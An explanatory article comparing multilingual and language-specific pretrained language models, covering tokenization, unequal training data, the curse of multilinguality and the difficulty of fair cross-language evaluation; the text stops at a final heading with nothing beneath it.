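# Multilingual and Language-Specific Pretrained Models, and Why Evaluating Them Across Languages Is Hard

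## What are multilingual and language-specific models, and what is being compared?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given part of a passage, it estimates what the rest is likely to be. A multilingual model learns this from text in many languages at once, using a single set of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). A language-specific or monolingual model learns wholly or mainly from text in one language. Both kinds exist for Finnish, French, Turkish and many other languages, and since about 2019 researchers have disagreed over which kind handles a given language better and how to tell.

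### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. *CamemBERT* (2019), by Martin, Muller and colleagues, describes the procedure for a French model of the same name. The procedure picks 15% of the words in a passage at random. Of those, it blanks out 80%, replaces 10% with random pieces of text and leaves 10% unchanged. The model guesses the original words, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make its next guesses slightly better. CamemBERT went through 100,000 rounds of this on large batches of text, which took a day on 256 graphics processors.

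Few users can afford to pretrain a new model for every task, so they reuse a finished one. CamemBERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage and turns each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, but does not write text. Users adapt an encoder by fine-tuning it. For example, to find the names of people and companies in Finnish news, a developer adds a small layer on top and trains the model further on sentences in which humans have marked the names. *Multilingual is not enough* (Virtanen, Kanerva and colleagues, 2019) used 13,498 such sentences for Finnish, a tiny amount of text compared with the billions of words used in pretraining.

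Generative models, such as GPT and today's chat assistants, write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. Users mostly prompt these models instead of fine-tuning them, stating the task in words and reading the answer. An encoder's test score therefore depends on its fine-tuning as well as its pretraining, while a generative model's score depends on the wording of the prompt.

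### The models themselves

Later models followed the pattern of BERT, an English encoder that Google released in 2018. Its multilingual version, mBERT, had the same kind of pretraining on the 104 largest Wikipedias combined. Facebook AI's XLM-R, introduced in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), replaced Wikipedia with more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages. Such models are attractive because they allow transfer, meaning that a developer can fine-tune on English examples, which are plentiful, and then use the model on Swahili or Urdu, where labelled examples are scarce. The drawback is that many languages share a fixed number of parameters, which leaves less capacity for each. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality.

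Language-specific encoders appeared soon after BERT. FinBERT, from the University of Turku, was trained on Finnish news, online discussions and web pages, and CamemBERT on 138 gigabytes of French web text. Similar models for Arabic, Dutch, Korean and other languages came out within a year or two.

Both kinds of model now have generative counterparts. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small generative model for each of 350 languages, 215 of which previously had no publicly available text-generating model of their own. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 60 language-specific encoders, 57 models that pair an encoder with a component that generates text, and larger generative models for nine European languages.

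The multilingual models are the big commercial and open ones, few of which were planned to be multilingual. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) call this "incidental multilingualism" in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*. Developers train on enormous web crawls that contain very unequal amounts of each language, and the models gain skill in the smaller languages as a side effect.

| Model | Type | Languages | Pretraining text | Vocabulary (pieces) |
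|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | encoder | 104 | Wikipedia | 119,547, shared |
| XLM-R | encoder | 100 | over 2 TB of web text | 250,000, shared |
| FinBERT | encoder | Finnish | 3.3 billion words and punctuation marks | 50,000 |
| CamemBERT | encoder | French | 138 GB of web text | 32,000 |
| Goldfish | generative | 350, one model each | at most the equivalent of 1 GB of English | 50,000 per language |
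| HPLT generative models | generative | 9, one model each | 100 billion tokens | about 256,000, from a multilingual model |

A model can be called "language-specific" because of its training text even if other parts of it are multilingual. Oepen and colleagues trained each model in the last row on one language but used the vocabulary of Google's multilingual Gemma 3.

### Tokens, vocabulary and fertility

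A model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokenizer splits text into these tokens. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list is full. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

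What counts as frequent depends on the sample, as one long Finnish word shows. *Valtiovarainministeri* means finance minister, and its parts are *valtio* (state), *varain* (of funds) and *ministeri* (minister). Virtanen and colleagues ran it through two tokenizers:

- FinBERT: valtiovarain + ministeri
- mBERT: valt + io + vara + in + minister + i

FinBERT splits the word into two tokens at the boundary between its parts, *valtio* and *ministeri*. mBERT breaks *valtio* in the middle and splits the *i* off *ministeri*, leaving *minister*, which happens to be the English and Swedish word. FinBERT's vocabulary is less than half the size of mBERT's, but all of it was learned from Finnish text, while mBERT's has to cover 104 languages.

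Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. Its minimum is 1, reached when every word of the text is in the tokenizer's vocabulary. On a sample of Finnish Wikipedia, Virtanen and colleagues counted 1.43 tokens per word or punctuation mark with FinBERT and 1.97 with mBERT. For English, they counted 1.14 with English BERT and 1.16 with mBERT, so the shared vocabulary barely raises the count for English. Even FinBERT's count is well above the English ones, partly because Finnish uses endings and compounds to express what English spreads over several words.

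Fertility is a rough guide to how well a tokenizer suits a language, and it can mislead. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine monolingual BERTs with mBERT. Only the Japanese model had higher fertility than mBERT, because its developers had chosen to split text into single characters.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose a multilingual model answers 80% of the questions on a test correctly in English and 60% on the Finnish version, while a Finnish-only model answers 65% correctly on the Finnish version. These invented scores alone don't establish that the Finnish-only model is better at Finnish, that the multilingual model is worse at Finnish than at English, or that Finnish is hard for models in general. Each claim needs its own comparison, made under different conditions.

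Choosing a test is easy when comparing a multilingual model with a language-specific one on a single language, since both can be given the same test. For someone who only wants to know which model to download, it is enough to use the same test and to fine-tune or prompt both models with equal care. Zhao and Aletras (2024) designed the experiments in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* for such users, reasoning that practitioners choose among ready-made models without looking into how each was made.

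Testing whether covering many languages *in itself* harms a model requires a more controlled comparison. FinBERT was trained on roughly 30 times as much Finnish text as the Finnish Wikipedia in mBERT's training data, from more varied sources, and it has its own vocabulary. If it outperforms mBERT, any of these differences could be the reason. Rust and colleagues therefore pretrained new models for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish on Wikipedia text alone. For each language, they trained two models on the same data, one with a tokenizer made for that language and one with mBERT's, so that a performance gap between them would point to the tokenizer.

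When one model is compared across several languages, the parameters and the tokenizer stay fixed, but the test changes. The Finnish questions have to match the English ones in content and difficulty, and the prompts and grading have to work equally well in both languages. Mukherjee and colleagues tested five models in 203 languages, using machine translation to produce the non-English prompts. They then had to audit the translations, because a low score caused by a garbled prompt looks the same as one caused by a weak model.

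The languages in this comparison never have equal amounts of training text, and whether that is a flaw depends on the question. A test of how well a product serves Finnish speakers doesn't need to correct for the imbalance, because it affects the quality those speakers get. But to claim that a model's design suits Finnish badly, a researcher has to separate the effect of the design from the effect of having less data.

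**Some studies compare many monolingual models to find out which language is harder to model.** Everything except the language should stay the same, including what the training text is about. The closest approach so far uses parallel text, in which the same sentences are translated into several languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) uses 50 small generative models trained this way, covering ten languages from Arabic to Turkish. Each language has about 20 million words from a single parallel corpus and five vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 81,920. Because the content is matched, if the Polish models do worse than the French ones, the cause cannot be a duller or noisier Polish corpus.

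Parallel text on that scale exists for few languages, so Chang and colleagues instead matched the amount of text across their 350 languages. They had to adjust for script, because computers store text as bytes and some scripts use more bytes than others. Khmer needs 3.91 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so they gave the Khmer model 3.91 times as many bytes. They acknowledge that their sources still differ in cleanliness and subject matter (news in one language, social media in another), and that perfect comparability is probably impossible. In their view, even direct translations are not perfectly comparable.

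### Likelihood and task scores, translated and native tests

Researchers use two kinds of evidence for any of these claims. The first is likelihood, the probability a model assigns to text it was not trained on. A model that has learned a language well assigns high probability to real sentences in it. Measuring this requires only unlabelled text, so researchers can do it even for languages that have no tests. Turning these probabilities into a score that is fair across tokenizers and scripts is a separate problem.

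The other kind is a score on a task, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly on a reading test or the share of names it finds in news articles. Task scores are closer to what users want, but they depend on the task, and the available tasks differ a good deal between languages.

MultiBLiMP tests grammar in many languages using pairs of sentences that differ in one spot, where one version is grammatical and the other is not. A model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical version the higher probability. Chang and colleagues report that their small monolingual models averaged 78.8% on this test over 74 languages, against 78.0% for a multilingual Gemma 3 model eight times as large. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in 121 languages, the same monolingual models scored 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The multilingual models of up to 1.7 billion parameters in that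 experiment scored no higher than 29.0%. A small model can evidently do well on a grammar test in a language and still fail to answer questions in it, so a claim that one model is better at Swahili than another needs to name the task.

Task benchmarks are either translated or native. A translated benchmark is written in one language, usually English, then translated into others by people or software. In XNLI, a well-known example, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Human translators put its test questions into 14 other languages, while software translated the far larger English training set. A native benchmark is originally written in the language it tests. KMMLU, for example, is a Korean counterpart to MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam across many school and professional subjects. It covers knowledge specific to Korea as well as the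 Korean language.

Translated tests keep the questions the same, as comparisons across languages require, though translation can introduce awkward wording and foreign subject matter. A native test avoids both problems and works well for ranking two models in one language. It does not work for comparisons across languages because, as *Apples to Apples?* explains, nobody has matched the difficulty of the Korean exam to that of the Indonesian one, so equal scores on the two do not show equal ability.

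### Who uses these numbers

Practitioners compare these models when choosing which one to use, and the differences are often slim. Across three tasks per language, Zhao and Aletras measured an average accuracy of 0.849 for a Spanish BERT and 0.852 for mBERT. The widest gap between BERT and mBERT in their five languages was in Hindi, where BERT scored 0.716 and mBERT 0.685. With margins this small, a different choice of tasks could plausibly change which model scores higher. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, recommends testing a candidate on the actual job and in the actual output format, because the models strongest at translation were not reliably strong at spotting errors.

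Mukherjee and colleagues observe that schools, hospitals and public services often justify deploying a model with broad claims of language support. Such claims can have at least three meanings. They can refer to the languages a model lists when asked, those in which it can produce recognisable text, or those in which it does useful work reliably. When they asked Llama 4 Maverick to list its supported languages, using 20 different wordings, it named anywhere from 1 to 183. On most of their tasks, the five models they tested attempted an answer more than 94% of the time but were correct much less often. A user who does not know the language well would have trouble noticing the errors.

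Governments fund them too. South Korea is running a contest among domestic teams to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others can build products. The second round gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgement and 25 to users, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). The three remaining teams each receive computing worth about 40 billion won over six months. Motif Technologies was eliminated even though it scored 47 on the international index that supplied most of the benchmark points, while the other teams scored 37, 35 and 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). After the organisers converted and combined the benchmark scores, only four points out of 40 separated the first team from the last. A different team led in each of the three categories. Motif filed an objection and asked for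 the detailed scores and criteria, while the ministry defended its weighting. The contest has since moved on to a third evaluation, which should produce two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

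## Why did language-specific models beat multilingual BERT?

Google released separate BERT models for English and Chinese and a multilingual model, mBERT, for other languages. It wrote in the documentation that it did not plan to release more single-language models, so mBERT was the only BERT available for most languages. mBERT soon had a reputation among researchers for performing worse than the monolingual versions, though at first the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In 2019, a group at the University of Turku in Finland set out to test this.

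### The first comparisons

*Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (Rönnqvist, Kanerva and colleagues, 2019) tested mBERT on three increasingly difficult tasks in English, German and four Nordic languages. Only English and German had a monolingual BERT for comparison, so the Nordic scores are for mBERT alone.

For the easiest task, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell, from a model's output, whether an auxiliary verb such as *has* or *will* was the main one in its sentence. The two kinds of model performed about equally. mBERT scored 1.8 percentage points higher in English and 2.0 lower in German.

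The second task, like pretraining, was to predict hidden words. The researchers hid 15% of the words in each sentence, and English BERT recovered 45.9% of the missing tokens, against 33.9% for mBERT. In German the figures were 43.9% and 28.1%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the monolingual models and mBERT split words into different tokens. But the researchers also read a sample of the guesses, and the monolingual models still did better. In English, 88% of the monolingual model's words fit the gap, against 72% of mBERT's.

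In the hardest task, the models had to write a missing passage between two given sentences. In English, half of English BERT's passages were sensible and on topic, compared with 7% of mBERT's. In German, the shares were 67% for German BERT and 17% for mBERT. mBERT mostly copied the neighbouring sentences or produced gibberish.

Rönnqvist and colleagues guessed that mBERT's problem was undertraining rather than multilinguality as such, since each language got only about a hundredth of the text and of the training effort. They could not test this because they lacked the resources to pretrain new multilingual models.

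The Turku group released FinBERT two months later. Its paper contains one of the strongest early results against mBERT, in parsing. A parser works out the grammar of a sentence by choosing, for each word, the word it depends on and the relation between them (subject, object and so on). The usual measure is the labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words for which both choices are right. On the main Finnish corpus, Virtanen and colleagues measured 91.9 with FinBERT and 86.3 with mBERT. mBERT also scored below the best earlier system, which did not use BERT and had reached 88.7.

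The same paper also shows that such gaps are hard to interpret. Virtanen and colleagues trained both models to sort texts into ten topics, once with news articles and once with posts from an online forum. With 1,000 training examples, FinBERT got 88.0% of the news articles right and mBERT 83.2%. On the forum posts, FinBERT scored 75.0% and mBERT 45.3%. Even with 100,000 examples, mBERT was 6 points behind on the forum posts. It probably lagged there because it was pretrained only on Wikipedia, while FinBERT's pretraining text included posts from a different Finnish forum. Virtanen and colleagues advised developers to cover the kinds of text they care about as well as the language. When they probed the two models for grammatical knowledge, such as the tense of the main verb, the differences were modest on most tests.

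*The ADAPT Enhanced Dependency Parser at the IWPT 2020 Shared Task* (2020), a paper from a parsing competition, also reports early trials in which a language-specific BERT beat mBERT every time except on one Polish corpus.

In *What the [MASK]?* (March 2020), Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy gathered 177 published results for 30 language-specific models in 18 languages. On average, the language-specific models beat mBERT on all of the common tasks. They led by 4.4 points for finding names, 6.4 for sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is positive or negative) and 0.7 for recognising paraphrases. mBERT came out ahead on only one task, choosing the right sense of a French noun. That task's training texts were machine-translated from English, which may have suited a multilingual model better.

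Nozza and colleagues say they copied the scores from papers and code repositories and did not re-run any experiments. Most of the scores therefore come from people introducing a new model, who chose the tests and fine-tuning themselves and had an interest in showing the model at its best. The collection also counts the Russian and Yoruba models as language-specific, although they started from mBERT's parameters and were then trained further on text in those languages. If such a model beats mBERT, the result shows only that extra training on a language helps with that language.

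None of this work could show why the monolingual models won, because any one of several differences from mBERT could explain their scores. Like FinBERT, the typical new model differed from mBERT in its training text and tokenizer as well as in the number of languages. Some also used a newer training recipe. CamemBERT, for example, followed RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT.

### The same text for both

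One way to narrow down the explanations is to train the monolingual model on no more text than mBERT had. Pyysalo, Kanerva and colleagues (2020) did this for 42 languages in *WikiBERT models*, pretraining a BERT for each on its Wikipedia alone. Parsers built on the WikiBERTs had an average LAS of 86.6, compared with 86.1 for parsers built on mBERT.

The average lead of half a point was much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, and results varied widely by language. The monolingual model scored higher in 28 of the 42 languages. Finnish gained most, from 87.6 to 90.8, and Belarusian lost most, from 81.8 to 79.8. English scores hardly changed. The researchers point out that Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which has far more text, so a multilingual model can apply what it learns from Russian to Belarusian. Finnish has few close relatives and a Wikipedia of reasonable size. The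 researchers saw signs that a dedicated model helped most for languages with between 100 million and 1 billion tokens of text, but called the data very noisy.

For languages with very little text, the monolingual advantage disappeared. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, pretrained monolingual BERTs on the Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba Wikipedias, trying four configurations for each language. mBERT did better on every task except Latvian part-of-speech tagging. In Mongolian named-entity recognition, it scored 64.7 and the best monolingual model scored 58.9. Each monolingual model trained for only about 20 hours on one graphics card. The models for the two larger languages were still improving when training stopped, while those for the two smaller ones had begun to memorise their training text.

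So monolingual BERTs were not always better than mBERT. It depended on the language, and apparently on how much text there was. But the WikiBERTs still differed from mBERT in both the languages they covered and their tokenizers, and either difference could explain a gain of 3 points for Finnish.

### Nine languages and five tasks

Rust and colleagues (circulated in 2020, published in 2021) began by redoing the comparison of released models under the same conditions. They took nine languages from eight families (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Turkish) and a publicly available monolingual BERT for each. The five tasks were named-entity recognition, sentiment analysis, answering questions about a passage, parsing, and part-of-speech tagging. They fine-tuned every model with the same procedure, repeating it three times with different random seeds.

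The gap was again large in Finnish parsing, where FinBERT reached a LAS of 94.4 and mBERT 88.7. Language-specific models also did better in Turkish, Korean and Arabic. The two kinds of model were close in English, Japanese and Chinese, and mBERT was slightly ahead on English question answering. In Indonesian, mBERT beat the monolingual IndoBERT on four of the five tasks, including question answering, where mBERT got 71.2% of the answers exactly right and IndoBERT got 66.8%.

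Averaged over the languages, monolingual models led by 0.4 points on finding names and 1.4 on sentiment. In the results Nozza and colleagues collected, the average leads on the same tasks were 4.4 and 6.4 points. The languages and test sets differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, a good part of the earlier advantage seems to have come from which models people chose to report and how they tested them.

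Rust and colleagues then looked up how much text each model had learned from. For English, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, the monolingual model and mBERT had seen similar amounts in that language. The Korean model had seen about twice as much Korean as mBERT, and the Turkish model more than 40 times as much Turkish. mBERT's Turkish text came from the Turkish Wikipedia, which has only about 104 million words.

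They also found that, on sample text, mBERT's tokenizer split Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish words into clearly more tokens than the monolingual tokenizers did. Only 5.6% of the Arabic model's vocabulary appeared in mBERT's.

Multilingual BERT trailed the language-specific models most in Finnish, Turkish, Korean and Arabic, where it also had much less training text and a much worse tokenizer. Russian was a partial exception because multilingual BERT had a worse tokenizer but the same amount of text, and it trailed by about 1 point on several tasks. Since the two disadvantages mostly occurred together, looking up more facts about the released models would not have separated their effects.

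### Crossing the model with the tokenizer

Rust and colleagues therefore turned to new Wikipedia-only models for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish. Each language got four variants.

Two of the models were monolingual BERTs pretrained from scratch for a million steps, one with the released monolingual model's tokenizer and the other with mBERT's. The mBERT vocabulary was trimmed to the tokens that occur in the target language's Wikipedia, which left 60,827 of the 119,547 tokens for Finnish.

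The other two variants started from mBERT. Its first layer, the embedding layer, is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, so a new tokenizer needs a new table. Rust and colleagues discarded the old table and trained a new one for 250,000 steps, keeping every other parameter of mBERT frozen. They did this once with the monolingual tokenizer and once, as a control, with mBERT's own tokenizer, because extra training on Finnish might improve results on Finnish with either tokenizer.

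The averages over the five languages (four for sentiment, since Finnish had no test) came out as follows.

| Model | Tokenizer | Names (F1) | Sentiment (% correct) | Questions (% exact) | Parsing (LAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released monolingual, mostly more text | its own | 91.1 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| New monolingual, Wikipedia only | monolingual | 90.8 | 91.9 | 67.3 | 82.0 |
| New monolingual, Wikipedia only | mBERT's | 90.5 | 90.6 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
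| mBERT, new embedding layer | monolingual | 90.7 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 82.3 |
| mBERT, new embedding layer | mBERT's | 90.3 | 90.7 | 66.4 | 81.7 |
| Released mBERT | its own | 90.4 | 90.0 | 66.3 | 81.0 |

(F1 combines the share of proposed names that are right with the share of real names that the model found.)

Five languages and five tasks, without a Finnish sentiment test, give 24 settings, each with two pairs of models to compare. Rust and colleagues report that the monolingual tokenizer did better in 38 of these 48 comparisons. At least five of the 38 are ties at the one decimal place they print, but the monolingual tokenizer is still well ahead. The differences range from zero to 6.1 points, with the largest in Indonesian question answering. They were most consistent in question answering and parsing, and small in part-of-speech tagging, where every model scores above 93%. In named entity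 recognition, the mBERT tokenizer did as well or better about half the time. Korean was the only language in which the monolingual tokenizer never did worse.

Replacing mBERT's tokenizer with a monolingual one and retraining only the embedding layer matched or improved on the original mBERT in 20 of the 24 settings. People tend to quote this result because it suggests that an existing model can be repaired without retraining all of it.

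The tokenizer swap explains only part of the improvement. In the control, mBERT kept its own tokenizer and had only its embedding layer retrained, yet it still beat the original in 15 of the 24 settings by the published scores. On Indonesian sentiment, both retrained versions scored 94.6%, up from 91.4%, so the new tokenizer added nothing there. In question answering, most of the gain came from the monolingual tokenizer, which added 1.6 points on average beyond the 0.1 from retraining alone.

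The third count measures the effect of extra training text. The released monolingual models did better than the new Wikipedia-only models in 18 of the 24 settings, and four of the six exceptions were Indonesian. The two groups used similar tokenizers, so the released models' extra text is the obvious reason for their lead. Their developers also used different training recipes, which may also have contributed.

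The answer varies from case to case. In Finnish parsing, FinBERT scores 94.4. A version trained only on Wikipedia scores 91.5, and switching that version to mBERT's tokenizer leaves the score unchanged. The released mBERT scores 88.7. About half of the 5.7-point gap is therefore associated with the extra text, and none of it with the tokenizer. The other half reflects whatever else separates a Finnish-only model from mBERT, including the 103 other languages and the smaller share of training time that Finnish received.

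The results are quite different for Korean question answering. The released model answers 74.2% of questions exactly right, the Wikipedia-only model 72.8%, the same model with mBERT's tokenizer 68.9%, and released mBERT 69.7%. Here the tokenizer accounts for most of the gap, and training one model on many languages does no visible harm.

Rust and colleagues concluded that monolingual models do better because they have more pretraining text and better-adapted tokenizers, not because they are monolingual. The averages mostly support this conclusion. When the text and tokenizers are roughly equal, the monolingual model leads mBERT by 0.6 points in parsing but trails it by 2.2 in question answering, which is not what we would expect if covering many languages were the main problem. Finnish parsing fits their conclusion least well.

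### What the design isolates and what it leaves open

Only the tokenizer changes within each pair, which improves on the earlier comparisons. But tokenizers can differ in several ways. The Korean model's vocabulary has 16,424 entries and the trimmed mBERT one has 66,268, so the two differ in size as well as in how well they fit Korean. The developers of the released models had also mostly built their tokenizers from their own larger collections of text, so a little information from that extra text entered the Wikipedia-only experiment through the vocabulary.

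The comparison between the monolingual and mBERT halves of the experiment is much weaker. The monolingual models were trained from scratch for a million steps, while the mBERT models were retrained for 250,000 steps with only their first layer updated. Freezing the other layers kept mBERT multilingual, as intended, but also prevented those layers from adapting to the new tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a multilingual model would have performed with good tokenizers for all its languages from the start.

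Rust and colleagues picked these five languages because they had the largest discrepancies in text and tokenization. The 38 out of 48 result therefore applies to languages that mBERT's tokenizer handles badly, and the same swap would presumably do little for Chinese or English.

IndoBERT, an Indonesian model, is uncased, meaning it converts all text to lower case and so loses the capital letters that help identify names. Rust and colleagues suspected that this was why it did badly against mBERT, and they made a cased tokenizer of the same size for their own Indonesian models. Indonesian also affected their estimates of how strongly performance rises with more text and with fewer tokens per word. Tokenization looked like the better predictor when Indonesian was included, but the correlation with text became much stronger when it was left out. They concluded that the two factors matter about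 equally, but acknowledged that they may have too few data points for firm statistics. Because one unusual model was enough to change the ranking, their result is best read as showing that both factors matter, without establishing that they matter equally.

All of these models are encoders of BERT's size, with roughly 100 million parameters except in those with the largest vocabularies, and the new ones were pretrained only on Wikipedia. Rust and colleagues pretrained each variant once, so a difference of 0.2 points in one setting could easily be chance. The experiment does not show how a tokenizer would affect a generative model thousands of times larger and trained on web text in every language it covers.

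In a more practical follow-up in the same paper, Rust and colleagues gave mBERT adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer can train for one language or task without changing the model itself. With adapters and a monolingual tokenizer, mBERT improved in 18 of the 24 settings. On question answering it averaged 68.4%, slightly above the released monolingual models at 68.0%, using no text beyond Wikipedia. In parsing it only matched the original mBERT at 81.0, well below the released monolingual models at 83.7.

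Tokenizers can also make a difference that accuracy does not show. Zhao and Aletras found that multilingual and monolingual models had similar accuracy in five languages, but they also tested methods that highlight the words behind a model's decision. They measured how faithful these explanations were, meaning how much the highlighted words actually drove the prediction. On two of their four measures, explanations were generally less faithful for XLM-R than for monolingual models of the same design, but more faithful for mBERT than for monolingual BERTs. The other two measures showed hardly any gap. Zhao and Aletras link the differences to tokenization because the gap was larger where the tokenizer split words into more pieces, though this evidence is a correlation.

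Researchers who build new monolingual models still use both explanations. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) attributes the weakness of mBERT and XLM-R in Finnish to inefficient tokenization and to the small share of Finnish in their training text. Both explanations are plausible given the findings of Rust and colleagues, but determining how much each contributes requires an experiment on the specific models and task.

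Comparing two released models doesn't isolate the effect of multilingual training, because the models also differ in their training text and tokenizer. FinBERT's score of 94.4, against 88.7 for multilingual BERT, is a good reason for a Finnish developer to use FinBERT for parsing. But the gap is ambiguous evidence about multilingual training, and the Korean scores show that a gap of similar size can have a different cause.

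## How much does unequal training data decide the comparison?

FinBERT was trained on about 30 times as much Finnish text as multilingual BERT was, and the extra text seems to explain about half of its lead in parsing. Researchers have to measure such a difference before they can correct for it, and measuring it is hard because every common unit of text favours some languages over others.

### Words, tokens and bytes

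Finnish words carry more meaning on average than English words, so a million Finnish words hold more content than a million English words. Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words, so a word count depends on the software that divides up the text. A token count depends on the tokenizer, and one that cuts Finnish into small pieces makes a Finnish collection look bigger than it is. A byte count depends on the script.

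Two of these units, storage size and token count, can give very different comparisons. The web text that Conneau and colleagues collected for XLM-R includes 56.8 gibibytes of French and 57.5 of Bulgarian (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), but 9.8 billion tokens of French and only 5.5 billion of Bulgarian.

The main reason is UTF-8, the standard way of storing characters as bytes. It uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for an Arabic or Cyrillic letter and three for a Chinese character. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, what a reader sees as one unit can be a consonant with several marks, each taking three bytes. The size of a text also depends on how many characters it needs, and Chinese needs far fewer than English to express the same thing.

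Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, combined the two effects in one number, the byte premium, which is the number of bytes a language needs for some content divided by the number English needs for the same content. If a script takes three bytes per character and its texts have 1.4 times as many characters as their English translations, the byte premium is about 4.2. The paper gives premiums for 1,155 languages, calculated from translated sentences. Burmese has a premium of 5.10 and Georgian 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. Premiums based on web translations, a standard translation test and the Bible correlated at above 0.9, and a hundred lines of text per language pair gave nearly the same values as a hundred thousand.

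It is less certain that scaling by the byte premium gives a better measure of how much text a model learned from. Arnett and colleagues found that the corrected amounts of text predicted multilingual models' test scores better than the reported amounts did, but an improvement that large would occur by chance 13% of the time.

Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed the literature and concluded that gaps between languages often shrink once researchers even out encoding, tokenization and the amount of text. Some of the evidence for this is disputed. Arnett and Bergen compared the Goldfish models of 154 languages, whose training text was already scaled by byte premium, and concluded that apparent effects of word structure were really effects of mismeasured data. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to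 Morphology* (2025) objects that the experiments they compared also differed in vocabulary size, training text and choice of languages, any of which could have closed the gap. A cleaner test would train two models per language, one on 10 mebibytes of text and one on 10 mebibytes times the byte premium, and change nothing else.

Researchers now commonly scale each language's training data by its byte premium to make comparisons fairer, but some languages may not have enough text. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) trained small English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese models on about one gigabyte of text multiplied by each language's byte premium. For larger models, it used 7 billion tokens for English, but a major public web collection did not have enough text for some languages to reach their targets.

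### How unequal the supply is

HPLT 3.0, the dataset that Oepen and colleagues built from 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages, contains about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. English has 16 trillion, Finnish 73 billion and Basque 3.2 billion, so there are about 220 English tokens for every Finnish one and 5,000 for every Basque one. These counts use the Gemma 3 tokenizer, and another tokenizer would change the ratios, but not by enough to matter at this scale.

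The token counts also don't reflect differences in quality. Fluent speakers of 23 languages read random samples, 348 documents per language on average, and marked the faulty ones. Oepen and colleagues estimate from the Bosnian sample that 66 to 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian are in another language, mostly Serbian. For Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, they estimate 19 to 31%, often in Spanish. The rate was at most a few percent for most other languages. Many smaller collections also lack variety, and in up to 25 of them more than half of the documents come from biblical websites.

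Judgements of quality also contain errors. One Czech reader marked 34% of texts as unnatural, while another marked 1%. The Bosnian problem is less subjective, and it matters for the comparison because a "Bosnian-only" model trained on this collection would learn mostly from Serbian.

### The curse of multilinguality

To measure the curse of multilinguality, Conneau and colleagues pretrained encoders of the same size on the Wikipedias of 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested each on XNLI. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which have little text. Beyond 15, scores fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

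They attributed this to limited capacity. When they made the models wider as they added languages, the 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one, though the 100-language model still performed worse.

Conneau and colleagues also trained monolingual BERTs for the seven languages. When trained on Wikipedia text, the German BERT scored 80.0% and the seven-language model 74.7% in German, but in Urdu the monolingual BERT scored 57.3% and the seven-language model 62.3%. The seven-language model had been fine-tuned only on English examples. When they fine-tuned it on the examples in all seven languages together, which a monolingual model cannot use, its average rose to 76.3%, against 73.4% for the monolingual models.

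Scores may also fall because each language gets a smaller share of training, unless training gets longer as languages are added. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) rules this out for models that read text as images and therefore have no tokenizer. It kept the amount of text and computation per language fixed as languages were added, and scores on the four original languages still fell on all five benchmarks. A larger model recovered the losses and did best on every benchmark. Rust and colleagues blamed poor tokenization for much of mBERT's weakness, but it cannot be the whole explanation for the curse, since these models have no vocabulary to share.

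DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) proposes that poor text, rather than limited model capacity, causes the curse of multilinguality. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language. Replacing ordinary English web text with curated text improved scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, with an average relative gain of 3.9%. Curating both halves raised the gain to 16.9%. These results are good evidence that text quality matters, but much weaker evidence that quality rather than capacity causes the curse, because all of the models are bilingual. Testing that claim would require comparing them with monolingual models or increasing the number of languages.

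### Ten thousand small models

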